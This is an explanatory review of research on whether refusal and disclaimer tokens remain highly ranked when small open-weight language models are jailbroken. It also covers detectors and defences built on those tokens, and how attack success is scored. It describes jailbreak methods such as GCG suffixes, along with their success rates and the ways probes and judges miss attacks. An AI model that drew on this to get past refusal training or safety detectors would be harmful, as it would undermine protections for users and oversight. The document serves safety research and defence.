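# Refusal and Disclaimer Tokens in the Next-Token Rankings of Jailbroken Language Models

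## How a language model ranks its next words, and what a jailbreak changes

A refusal token is a unit of text that commonly opens a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "Cannot". Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. When a jailbroken model complies, refusal tokens and the opening words of warnings often remain among its most probable next tokens, a few places below the word it outputs. Researchers have built detectors that use these tokens, and defences that raise their probability while the model generates its answer. They disagree about whether the tokens show that the model internally represents the harm, or only that training made apologies more likely in certain contexts. Nearly all the measurements come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models have about 7 to 13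 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Logits, softmax and rank

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word: "breaking" may be a single token, or a model may build it from "break" and "ing". At every step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

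$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $t$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change. The temperature has no effect at $t = 1$. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution.

Because an exponential is never zero, every token gets some probability, even one that could not sensibly come next. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) connects this property with the incoherence of some generated text. The rank of "Sorry" after a jailbreak can therefore be informative, but the fact that it has a non-zero probability is not.

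Suppose a harmful request has got past a model's training, and these are the five most probable first tokens of its answer. The numbers are invented.

| Rank | Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure | 10.00 | 0.980 |
| 2 | Here | 5.42 | 0.010 |
| 3 | I | 4.72 | 0.005 |
| 4 | To | 3.81 | 0.002 |
| 5 | Sorry | 3.11 | 0.001 |

The other tokens in the vocabulary have a combined probability of 0.002. A token's rank is its position when all tokens are ordered from most to least probable. "Sorry" ranks fifth out of tens of thousands, but "Sure" is 980 times as probable. Temperature changes this ratio without changing the ranking. At $t = 0.5$ the ratio grows to about 960,000, and at $t = 2$ it shrinks to about 31.

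Tokens of the same rank can also have very different probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe positions in a text where the probability is spread over tens or hundreds of reasonable tokens, and others where one or a few tokens have most of it. If the top five tokens are nearly level, the fifth can have a probability of almost 0.2. If the top token has 0.98, the fifth can have at most 0.005. A study that reports only ranks therefore leaves out most of what determines whether a refusal will ever appear.

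### Picking a token

Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it is deterministic, as *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) explains. Sampling methods draw tokens at random and can give a different answer on each run. With the probabilities in the table above, greedy decoding always outputs "Sure", and it would still do so if "Sure" had a probability of 0.40 and "Sorry" had 0.39.

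The simplest kind of sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. Holtzman and colleagues found that this produces rambling text, because the many thousands of improbable tokens together carry enough weight to turn up regularly. Two common methods cut off this tail:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. In the table, "Sorry" stays in the draw if k is 5 and drops out if k is 3.
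- Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the set for the table contains "Sure" and nothing else, so top-p sampling gives the same first word as greedy decoding.

When the cut-off leaves refusal tokens in, sampling can produce a refusal that greedy decoding never shows. If a model refuses a given request in 5% of its sampled answers, the chance of at least one refusal in 100 independent answers is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. If the chance per answer is 0.001, which is the probability of "Sorry" in the table, the chance of at least one refusal in 100 answers is only about 9.5%.

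Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, estimated the probability of refusal by drawing 100 answers to each prompt from Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, and taking the share that began with a refusal phrase. A hundred draws are too few when the probability is close to 0 or 1, since a true probability of 0.999 will usually give 100 refusals out of 100, as a probability of 1 would. They avoided this problem by reading the score of a refusal token directly from the model's output at the first position. That takes one step of computation instead of 100 complete answers and has no sampling error. It measures something slightly different, though, because a token such as "I" can begin either "I cannot help with that" or "I can help with that". Hu and colleagues found that in first position it usually led to a refusal.

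### Safety training and jailbreaks

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost anything. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further, typically on example conversations and human judgements of its answers. Part of this training teaches it to open with a refusal when a request is harmful. The opening strongly influences what follows because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own output. For example, the token "cannot" is very likely after "Sorry, I" but not after "Sure, here is".

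A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It changes only the text the model receives, not the parameters, so whatever safety training put into the network is still there. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SafeDecoding* that jailbreaks succeed because tokens that lead towards the harmful answer, starting with a word like "Sure", come to dominate the next-token distribution. They also found refusal openings still among the top tokens.

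A jailbreak can greatly increase how often a model complies with harmful requests. Xu and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, complied with 8% of plainly worded harmful requests in a standard test set when no defence was in place. Under one automated attack, which they tried on 50 requests, it complied with all of them. The same attack raised compliance from 0% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Safety training had clearly worked much better in Llama 2 than in Vicuna, but the attack made both models less safe.

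### Refusals, disclaimers and how researchers count success

A refusal replaces an answer, while a disclaimer is a warning or moral caveat that may accompany one, as when a model gives instructions and adds that they are for educational purposes only. The term safety token covers refusal tokens and the opening tokens of disclaimers. Researchers do not always distinguish refusals from disclaimers. Xu and colleagues use "safety disclaimers" for "I", "Sorry" and "As", which open refusals in their examples. The token alone often does not show which of the two will follow, since "As" can begin "As an AI, I cannot" or "As a precaution, wear gloves".

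This distinction affects the attack success rate, the number most jailbreak studies report, which is the share of attempts that get the harmful answer out of the model. The cheapest way to decide which answers count is to search each one for phrases from a fixed list and count it as a success if none appears. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main measure on about 215,000 answers, at no cost, and acknowledges that the search can misclassify an answer that complies but mentions a refusal phrase. The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer fulfils the request.

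Xu and colleagues searched each answer for refusal phrases and also had GPT-4 rate its harm from 1 to 5. Their phrase list includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "I do not" and the bare words "As an", so an answer that began "As an experienced locksmith, I would start with" would count as a refusal. For one attack on Vicuna, the phrase search counted 44 of 50 answers (88%) as successes, while the average harm rating was 4.92, or 246 points in total. Even if all 44 successes were rated 5, the other six answers had at least 26 points between them, an average of at least 4.3. GPT-4 therefore rated as very harmful several answers that the phrase search had counted as refusals.

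*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared phrase searches with other ways of spotting refusals, using a set of answers chosen to be difficult. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are real refusals with the share of real refusals that get flagged. A perfect score is 100. The phrase search scored 71.0, and GPT-4 scored 98.1 with the best of several prompts the researchers tried. Most of the problem categories for an early version of the paper's own classifier involved answers that complied but contained caveats or warnings.

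The more warnings the list includes, the worse this gets. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied answers to students in a cyber-defence competition, and their patterns for refusals included phrases like "potentially harmful" and "could be used for". On 200 answers that three of the authors also labelled by hand, the patterns marked 50.0% as refusals and the human majority marked 35.0%. (The 200 can hardly be a plain random sample, as the paper describes them, because the patterns flagged only 12.2% of the full set of 2,390. The size of the overcount in the full set is therefore unclear.)

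The position of the refusal phrase in the answer also matters. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on testing models for bias rather than on jailbreaks, includes a hand check of 67 answers that a filter had flagged. The phrase came at the start of 54 answers, all of which were real refusals. The other 13 included four substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle. Searching only the opening avoids mistaking such answers for refusals, but it doesn't help with an answer that opens with an apology and then complies.

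Searching for refusal phrases to measure how often jailbreaks succeed is a particular problem for research on safety tokens. A defence that makes "I cannot" more probable will lower the measured success rate, even when the harmful content follows a sentence later.

Phrase searches can also count a failed jailbreak as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that was supposed to write an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, but instead warned parents about its dangers. The warning contained no phrase from the list, so the search counted it as a successful jailbreak. Davis and colleagues also tested a search of the opening words on answers that people had already sorted by type. It misclassified about 12% of full, compliant answers as refusals and every incoherent answer as a success.

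Researchers who use a judge model can at least tell it how to treat caveats. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tells its judge to count harmful assistance as compliance "even if partial or caveated", and *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) tells its judge to do the same when an answer expresses concern but still gives the requested content.

But judges can be badly wrong. Davis and colleagues asked three judge models of 8 to 12 billion parameters a bare yes-or-no question, and on average the judges missed 62% of the full, compliant answers, far more than the phrase search did. For a single attack on one 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another, though each judge scored a separate run of the attack. In their own method, a model reconstructs the request from the answer alone, and the answer counts as a success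 only if the reconstruction matches the original request. This narrowed the range for that attack to between 36% and 48%, but it missed many real successes. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same scorer.

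## Apologies and warnings that stay near the top, and five explanations for them

An attack success rate reflects only the answers a jailbroken model gave. In 2024, Xu and colleagues looked at the token probabilities behind such answers and found refusal tokens still ranked near the top, which they took as a sign that the model was in some sense aware of the attack. They built a defence called SafeDecoding on this finding, and other researchers have since made similar claims about awareness.

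### The 2024 observation

Xu and colleagues illustrate the finding with a figure showing Vicuna-7B's first-token probabilities after a harmful request and a suffix produced by GCG. GCG is an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes it comply. "Sure" has by far the highest probability. "I", "Sorry" and "As" rank lower, and the model rejects the request if it samples one of them.

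The paper reports an analysis of Llama 2 and Vicuna under several attacks, but its claim is weaker in the method section than in the abstract. The abstract states that safety disclaimers appear among the top tokens. The method section states only that a sequence like "Sorry, I cannot" has a "non-zero" probability. Every sequence has a non-zero probability in every language model, so only the abstract's claim is informative about jailbroken models.

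When Xu and colleagues present this observation, they don't report how often a refusal token stays near the top in successful jailbreaks, or its typical rank, so their figure may or may not show a typical case. They also don't show the ranking for a harmless request. If a user asked Vicuna to suggest a name for a cat, "I" might rank third because the model could begin "I think Biscuit would suit her". In that case, finding "I" at rank three under an attack wouldn't be evidence that the model had detected harm. Xu and colleagues didn't need this information to test how well their defence worked, but a claim about awareness depends on it.

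### Later measurements

Later papers fill in parts of this, again for small models. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, gives average first-token probabilities for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. On average, no opening dominates for the harmless requests, and the most probable is "Here", at 0.26. Refusals rely on a handful of tokens and typically start with "I". Because these are averages, "Here" could have a probability near 1 on a quarter of the harmless requests and near 0 on the rest.

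*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) measures how much probability refusal tokens get on harmless prompts. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of an answer in parallel over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. On 95% of harmless prompts, the refusal tokens had a combined probability of at most 0.0059 in one model with 8 billion parameters and 0.0022 in another with 7 billion. A refusal probability of 0.001 on a harmful request would be unremarkable in either model. These values don't carry over to a model like Vicuna, which writes from left to right, but any claim about refusal tokens needs a baseline of this kind.

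*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports actual ranks for the word "sorry" through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token would rank first if the computation stopped there. In 17 answers to harmful requests, "sorry" never ranked first at layer 18 and always did by layer 23. The model refused all 17 requests, so the ranks show how a refusal forms inside the network but not what remains of it when a jailbreak succeeds.

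### What the researchers took the tokens to mean

Xu and colleagues write that the surviving refusal tokens reveal "an inherent awareness of the model of jailbreak attacks". Taken literally, the phrase refers to awareness of the attack, not of the harm. A model could detect that a prompt looks like a trick without representing what the trick is for, or detect that a request is dangerous but miss the trick.

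Hu and colleagues compared toxic with benign prompts and found that refusals were more probable for the toxic ones, even when the model went on to answer. They write that "it is as though some part of the LLM wants to refuse", but the motivation to be helpful wins. Later they suggest that their detector may partly pick up the model's "intention to refuse". Their evidence is better suited to a claim about harm than a single figure is, because it includes harmless prompts. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, which made up only about a quarter of the toxic prompts in one of their main test sets. A tendency to refuse also doesn't show that a model recognises harm, since the model could lean towards refusing certain kinds of sentence without representing the reason.

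In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from complete warnings instead of token probabilities. They noticed that a jailbroken model sometimes adds a disclaimer after finishing a harmful answer. They conclude that the model's awareness of safety persists throughout the answer but is "suppressed by the drive for coherent generation". They test for this awareness by adding the start of a warning to unfinished answers.

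A warning at the end is weak evidence for this. It comes after the harmful text is complete, so whatever produced it may not have been active earlier. A closing warning is also fluent, since instructions for fireworks or medicines often end with one. The tendency toward fluent text that Zhao and colleagues say suppresses the warning could equally produce it.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), also a defence paper, similarly claims that a "safety prior persists in hidden states" even when the model's output doesn't express it. This prior could be a habit of refusing as easily as a judgement about harm.

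### Five explanations

At least five explanations would put safety tokens on the list of candidates, and several could be true at once.

The simplest explanation is that every token has some probability. This accounts for the "non-zero" wording but little else. If refusal tokens were ranked by chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, "Sorry" would usually rank in the thousands, so something else must raise it to fifth.

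Some refusal tokens, such as "I" and "As", may stay near the top because they also open harmless answers. How often they do so depends on the model and the questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) pooled repeated answers from two 8-billion-parameter models to WMDP, a set of questions that test hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened the large majority of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and almost none of its compliant answers, which most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). For Qwen3-8B, "I" and "As" together opened most refusals and almost no compliant answers. The first word is therefore a good sign of a refusal on technical questions like these. Questions that ask for an opinion or a personal letter would presumably draw many more harmless answers that start with "I".

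Jailbreaks make the first word of a response a less reliable sign of whether the model is refusing. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) examined pairs of prompts in which the model refused the plain request and complied with a jailbroken version. In about 10% of the pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer started with the same word, so the paper calls its reliance on the first token a limitation.

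Even "Sorry" can express confusion rather than refusal. A GCG suffix is often a jumble of markup and word fragments, to which a natural reply is "Sorry, I don't understand the last part of your message." Automatically compiled lists of safety tokens are even more ambiguous. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) extracts the ten strongest safety tokens of several models. They include "and", "your" and "is" for Gemma-2-9B, and "that" and "with" for Llama-3.1-8B. A test for whether any token on such a list ranks high would be positive for nearly every prompt.

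One explanation is verbal habit, which safety training alone can produce. The training strengthens the link between phrases like "I'm sorry" and features of harmful requests, such as the word "bomb" or a demand for step-by-step instructions. A model with this habit would rank "Sorry" higher whenever enough of these features were present, even when a jailbreak had succeeded. It would not need any internal state that tracks harm.

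The apologies and warnings might also come from an internal state that tracks sensitive subject matter, such as weapons, sex or drugs, rather than whether anyone would get hurt. Some mistakes made by Hu and colleagues' detector fit this explanation. It gave "Tell me something risque" one of the highest toxicity scores among the harmless prompts. It gave one of the lowest scores among the toxic prompts to a request for the best version of Walter White's recipe. White is a television character who makes methamphetamine, but the request contains no alarming word. The detector seems to have responded to vocabulary in these cases. But Hu and colleagues picked out its most extreme errors, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

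The last explanation, harm recognition, is that the model has an internal state that tracks whether a request or an answer is harmful and raises the refusal tokens in the ranking. This state would distinguish a request for help poisoning someone from a request for help treating a poisoning, even though the two share most of their vocabulary. Under a jailbreak it would still push towards refusal, but other influences, such as the instruction to stay in character, would push harder towards an answer.

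Harm recognition and verbal habit can coexist in a model, so the two explanations differ in what causes the token's rank. A model could represent harm well and still rank "Sorry" near the top because of habit, if the representation had no influence on that token.

### What each explanation predicts

Five kinds of test can help separate these explanations. Researchers can compare harmful requests with harmless ones, and with safe requests that sound alarming. They can also test models that never had safety training, replace a familiar disclaimer with another that means the same thing, and change a suspected harm state inside the network to see how the tokens are affected. The table gives each explanation's prediction for the rank of the safety tokens, relative to their rank when an ordinary chat model receives a harmful request.

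| Explanation | Harmless request | Borderline request | No safety training | Reworded disclaimer | Changed harm state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token has some probability | Same | Same | Same | No pattern | No effect |
| Ambiguous openers | Same for "I" and "As" | Same for "I" and "As" | "I" and "As" may still rank high | No pattern | No effect |
| Verbal habit | Lower | High if worded like requests refused in training | Much lower | Much less likely | No effect |
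| Sensitive topic | Lower, unless the topic is the same | High | Perhaps still raised | About as likely | No effect if the topic state stays fixed |
| Harm recognition | Lower | Low | Low, even if a harm state exists | About as likely | Ranks follow the state |

All of these tests are less clean than they look in the table. The comparison with harmless requests works only if the requests differ only in harm. A question about cooking is a poor match for "Explain how to steal a car without the key" because it also differs in topic. "Explain how thieves steal cars without the key, so I can protect mine" is much closer. If the harmful request came inside a jailbreak, the harmless one needs the same wrapper. Otherwise the wrapper, or the model's confusion about it, could have raised "Sorry" in the ranking.

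For borderline requests, researchers often use XSTest, a set of safe prompts with sensitive content. One example Zhao and colleagues quote is "What's the best way of stealing a car in GTA 4?", which is about a video game. If "Sorry" rose as much for this question as for one about stealing a real car, that would favour sensitive topic or verbal habit over harm recognition as the explanation. A smaller rise would be less decisive, because developers can train a model on such examples, and it could then learn the exceptions as further habits.

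A model without safety training hasn't been trained to refuse, but it has been trained on a great deal of text in which dangerous subjects come with warnings. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on next-token scores from several models, including GPT-2, an early model trained only to predict text. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a detector ranks toxic prompts above benign ones. The maximum is 100, and random guessing would score about 7 on their data. The detector scored 63 with GPT-2 and 91 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so next-token scores contain some information about toxicity even without refusal training. However, the detector uses the scores of the whole vocabulary, so this doesn't show that GPT-2 raised the score of "Sorry". GPT-2 is also much smaller than Llama 2, so safety training may not account for the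 whole gap.

Rewording a warning changed its probability greatly in the one comparison that Zhao and colleagues report. They measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was, after a jailbreak attack, to continue "Note that this is" with different phrases. Converted from their loss values, the probability of each token was roughly 0.56 for "illegal and unethical" and roughly 0.10 for "against the law". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so the model seems to prefer a stock expression, as the verbal habit explanation predicts. But the comparison covers only answers to attack prompts, and the phrases may also differ in probability after a harmless answer. The relevant quantity is how much more probable each phrase becomes when the answer is harmful. An unusual phrase could be improbable after both kinds of answer and still gain as much as a familiar one.

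Changing a harm state inside the model is the most direct test, but also the easiest to misread. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity that is stronger for harmful requests, strengthens it, and sees "Sorry" rise to the top of the ranking. The pattern may represent harm, or it may only trigger refusal, in which case strengthening it would raise "Sorry" for any request. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to find an effect that a harm state should have and a refusal trigger should not, such as a change in the model's answer when asked whether a request would hurt anyone.

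### The argument that the model recognises harm

Claims that a jailbroken model recognises the harm and complies anyway rest on an argument with four premises, which researchers seldom state in full.

1. Safety tokens rank high when a model answers a harmful request.
2. They rank higher than they do for matched harmless requests.
3. A representation of harm inside the model causes the difference.
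4. This representation is active while the model complies.

Therefore the model recognises the harm and complies anyway.

The figure from Xu and colleagues is evidence only that safety tokens rank high, and only for one request. Showing that they rank higher on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones would rule out two explanations, the non-zero probability of every token and the ambiguity of words like "I". It would not rule out verbal habit, because harmful requests also trigger a habit more than harmless ones do. It would not rule out recognition of a sensitive topic either, unless the harmless requests were also matched on topic.

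Most of the disagreement is therefore about the causal premise. Supporters can point out that jailbreaks often disguise the wording of a request. If "Sorry" stays near the top after the words linked with refusals in training are gone, a habit tied to those words can't be the cause. A sceptic can reply that the habit may be tied to subtler features, which may survive the disguise. But the more abstract those features must be, and the more closely they follow real harm across paraphrases, languages and fictional settings, the less a habit of responding to them differs from a representation of harm.

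The premise that the representation is active during compliance has to be stated separately because researchers often look for harm representations with plainly worded requests, which the model refuses. The representation they find might be missing when a jailbreak succeeds, and something else might then be keeping the refusal tokens near the top. Even if the representation does affect the first word of a jailbroken answer, it may fade over the hundreds of words that follow.

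*Before the Last Token* (2026) uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. Researchers often probe at the final token of the prompt, where the model computes the first word of its answer. The paper collected jailbreak prompts that such a probe had missed and located the original harmful request inside them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probe score was 0.998 somewhere within the harmful request but only 0.174 at the final token. Two other models of about 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the score stayed high at the final token, at about 0.9 in the examples from one test set.

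One possible explanation is that the network detects the harm when it processes the request, but this information doesn't reach the position where the answer begins. That would support the idea that the model represents harm, but cast doubt on whether the representation is active while the model complies. The evidence is limited, however. The researchers could find the original request word for word in only 35% to 55% of the missed prompts, and the rest probably include jailbreaks that rewrite the request. The request's score is the highest across all its tokens, so it can reach a high value more easily than the score at a single position. The researchers also included only prompts that the probe had missed, which by definition had low scores at the final token, so the results don't measure how common the pattern is among jailbreaks in general.

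The absence of highly ranked safety tokens is poor evidence that a model fails to recognize harm, even though their presence can be evidence that it does. If a very effective jailbreak pushed "Sorry" down to rank 5,000, the argument's first premise would be false for that request, but the model might still represent the harm in activity that no longer influenced the first word.

### When a network represents something

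The causal premise depends on what it means for a network to represent harm. In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal activity at all, and in that sense the premise would be trivial. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their usage into three criteria that researchers can test. A pattern of activity represents a property if:

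- it carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform its task;
- it can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, because philosophers disagree about the details.

A successful probe for harm would meet only the information criterion. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that bases representation on carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. That standard is easy to meet. If refusal tokens score higher for harmful requests, their scores carry information about harm, and so would the scores of any word that is more common in answers about weapons. The use criterion also requires that the model's behaviour change if a researcher removes the information and leaves everything else unchanged. For safety tokens,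 the test is to change the harm state and see whether their ranks change.

A model that treats a question about killing a computer process as violent has misrepresented a harmless request as harmful. A jailbreak could cause the opposite mistake, making the model represent a harmful request as harmless fiction. The model would then comply because it had failed to recognise the harm, and the argument's conclusion would be false. If the model instead represents the harm correctly but something outweighs that representation, the conclusion could be true. Both kinds of jailbreak may exist, and a high rank for "Sorry" doesn't show which kind a given prompt is.

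*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general and so less useful as explanations. It also argues that a list meant for diagnosing representation does not need a misrepresentation criterion. The first objection matters for harm because a state might influence refusals in conversation but do nothing when the same model writes code. On Harding's account, that state may count as a representation of harm for the first task but not the second. The argument's conclusion that "the model" recognises harm is not limited to a particular task.

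Harding's criteria also apply to components of a system, not to the whole system. A thermostat has a part that represents temperature, but few people would say that the thermostat recognises that the room is cold. Even if all four premises were true in her sense, they would show that a component of the model represents harm, and it would take a further step to conclude that the model recognises harm.

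Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more because they want to know when a model has something close to a belief, meaning an internal tag that marks statements as true or false and helps decide the model's output. They propose four requirements, each a matter of degree. They wrote these for truth, but they also apply to harm with small changes.

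Accuracy would require the harm tag to be right in clear cases. Coherence would require it to stay the same when a request is rephrased and to change when the meaning changes, as between "how to poison a dog" and "how to stop a dog eating poison". Uniformity would require the same tag to work for fraud, weapons and harassment. Use would require the model to rely on the tag when it produces output.

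A probe can seem accurate and still fail the coherence requirement. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. The probes had been built from sentences without negations, and when the researchers added sentences with "not", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. A probe for harm has the same problem, because harmful requests in test sets also tend to be on sensitive topics, contain alarming words and be the kind of request a model refuses.

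Accuracy is often harder to test for harm than for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend testing on settled questions, such as whether Paris is in France, but many questions about harm are not settled. For example, people disagree about whether a model should explain lock-picking. If a tag differs from the researchers' labels on such requests, it might be wrong, or it might reflect a different but reasonable standard. Clear cases avoid this problem, but they are also the cases that verbal habit handles best.

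Herrmann and Levinstein's work also weakens the sceptical argument that a language model doesn't represent harm because it only predicts the next word, or because safety training only rewards refusing. They reject the parallel argument about truth because it infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in many areas because it helped. Training that rewards refusals could likewise produce a representation of harm, since a model that tracked harm would refuse the right requests more reliably than one that followed surface features. Whether training did produce one is an empirical question.

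The use requirement is closest to the debate about safety tokens, but it is less specific than the argument needs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to tell the truth. Similarly, a representation of harm could help a model write a convincing villain or give a harmful answer that works. The model would then be using the representation, but this might do nothing to raise "Sorry" in the rankings. The argument needs a representation that pushes towards refusal in particular, and continues to do so while the model complies.

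## Whether refusal tokens rank higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones

The argument that a jailbroken model recognises harm depends on safety tokens ranking higher for harmful requests than for matched harmless ones. This difference is easy to show when the model refuses. In the *SDialog* averages, "I" had a first-token probability of 0.95 on plainly worded harmful requests, while the most probable first token on harmless requests had a probability of 0.26. For jailbreaks, the question is whether a difference remains when the model answers the harmful request.

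Most of the evidence comes from detectors, which classify prompts as harmful or harmless using probabilities that the protected model already computes. If a detector works, these probabilities must differ between the two groups. But the difference may lie in tokens unrelated to refusal, or come from a prompt's topic or odd formatting rather than from harm. The studies also mostly use scores and probabilities, not ranks.

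### MULI, from sampled refusals to first-token scores

Before building their 2024 detector, MULI, Hu and colleagues ran a pilot on Llama 2 with 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to chatbots. They compared counting refusals in sampled answers with reading the logit of a single refusal token at the first position.

| Measure | Accuracy | Toxic prompts caught at 10% false alarms | Toxic prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
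|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sampled answer refuses | 78.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals among 100 sampled answers | 80.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 81.0% | 30% | 9% |
| Logit of "Cannot" | 75.5% | 45% | 13% |
| Logit of "I" | 78.5% | 47% | 31% |

Guessing would get 50% right. The accuracies are slightly flattering, because each uses the threshold that worked best on these same 200 prompts.

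The top row matters most for jailbreaks. Checking whether a single answer was a refusal gave 78.0% accuracy, so most of the accuracy comes from Llama 2 openly refusing toxic prompts and answering benign ones. The refusal probability that remains when the model answers can add only a few points. The logits did help when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that allowed one false alarm among the 100 benign prompts, the logit for "I" still caught 31 toxic ones. But Hu and colleagues don't report separate results for the toxic prompts that Llama 2 answered, and a claim about jailbreaks depends on that group.

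A model can also give a refusal phrase a high probability and then answer the prompt. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" to predict refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled responses. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that in nearly a quarter of pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, "I can't" was more probable for the answered prompt.

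MULI itself uses every token in the vocabulary. It takes each token's probability $p_i$ at the first position, converts it to log-odds, rescales the result to a common mean and spread, and adds everything up with one weight per token:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i(x), \qquad z_i = \text{Norm}\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)$$

Hu and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression on 4,698 benign and 384 toxic prompts. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them almost to zero, so the score depends mainly on a limited set of tokens. Once fitted, the detector takes almost no compute to run.

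The test set had 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which allows about four false alarms, MULI caught 42.54% of the toxic prompts, or 154. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 5.25%, or 19. The logit of "Cannot" alone caught 8.29%, more than LlamaGuard, but LlamaGuard did better at higher false-positive rates.

Such a strict threshold makes sense because most real prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 were toxic, about 30% of the prompts MULI flagged at this setting would be toxic, compared with 5% for LlamaGuard. MULI's lead over other classifiers depends on the data, however. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another set of real conversations, where the toxic prompts were more blatant, MULI caught 66.85% of them at the same false-positive rate and OpenAI's moderation service caught 63.74%.

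Of the 362 toxic test prompts, 91 were jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of these MULI caught, but the totals set a minimum. At a false-positive rate of 10%, MULI caught 356 toxic prompts, and only 271 of the 362 were not jailbreaks, so it must have caught at least 85 of the 91. The first-token scores of most of these jailbreaks therefore differed from those of typical benign prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1% the minimum is only 23, and at 0.1% it is zero. But Llama 2 may have refused many of the jailbreaks, and the text wrapped around the harmful requests could also have raised the scores. No one designed these prompts to fool the detector, either. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested MULI against adversarial attacks or on models whose safety training a malicious user has removed.

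### Very small probabilities

When Hu and colleagues gave the regression raw probabilities instead of log-odds, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) fell from 91.3 to 36.5. Guessing would score about 7. The best accuracy with raw probabilities was 92.88%, the same as calling every test prompt benign. Log-probabilities did as well as log-odds.

This is because differences between logarithms reflect ratios. If "Sorry" goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, it becomes 100 times as probable and its log-odds rise by 4.6. Its raw probability rises by less than 0.01, about the same as when "Sure" goes from 0.50 to 0.51. The regression could compensate by giving "Sorry" a very large weight, but the penalty discourages large weights, so it may explain part of the gap between the two versions.

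Raw probabilities worked at a false-positive rate of 10%, where they detected 86.7% of toxic prompts, against 98.3% for log-odds. At 1%, they detected only 1.1%, against 81.2%. This pattern would make sense if open refusals made most toxic prompts easy to detect and the rest differed from benign prompts mainly in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never output.

MULI's success is therefore weaker evidence for the claim about ranks than it seems. If "Sorry" rose from rank 5,000 to rank 500 on toxic prompts, a detector could use the change even though "Sorry" would still not be among the model's top candidates.

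### The changing weight of "Sorry"

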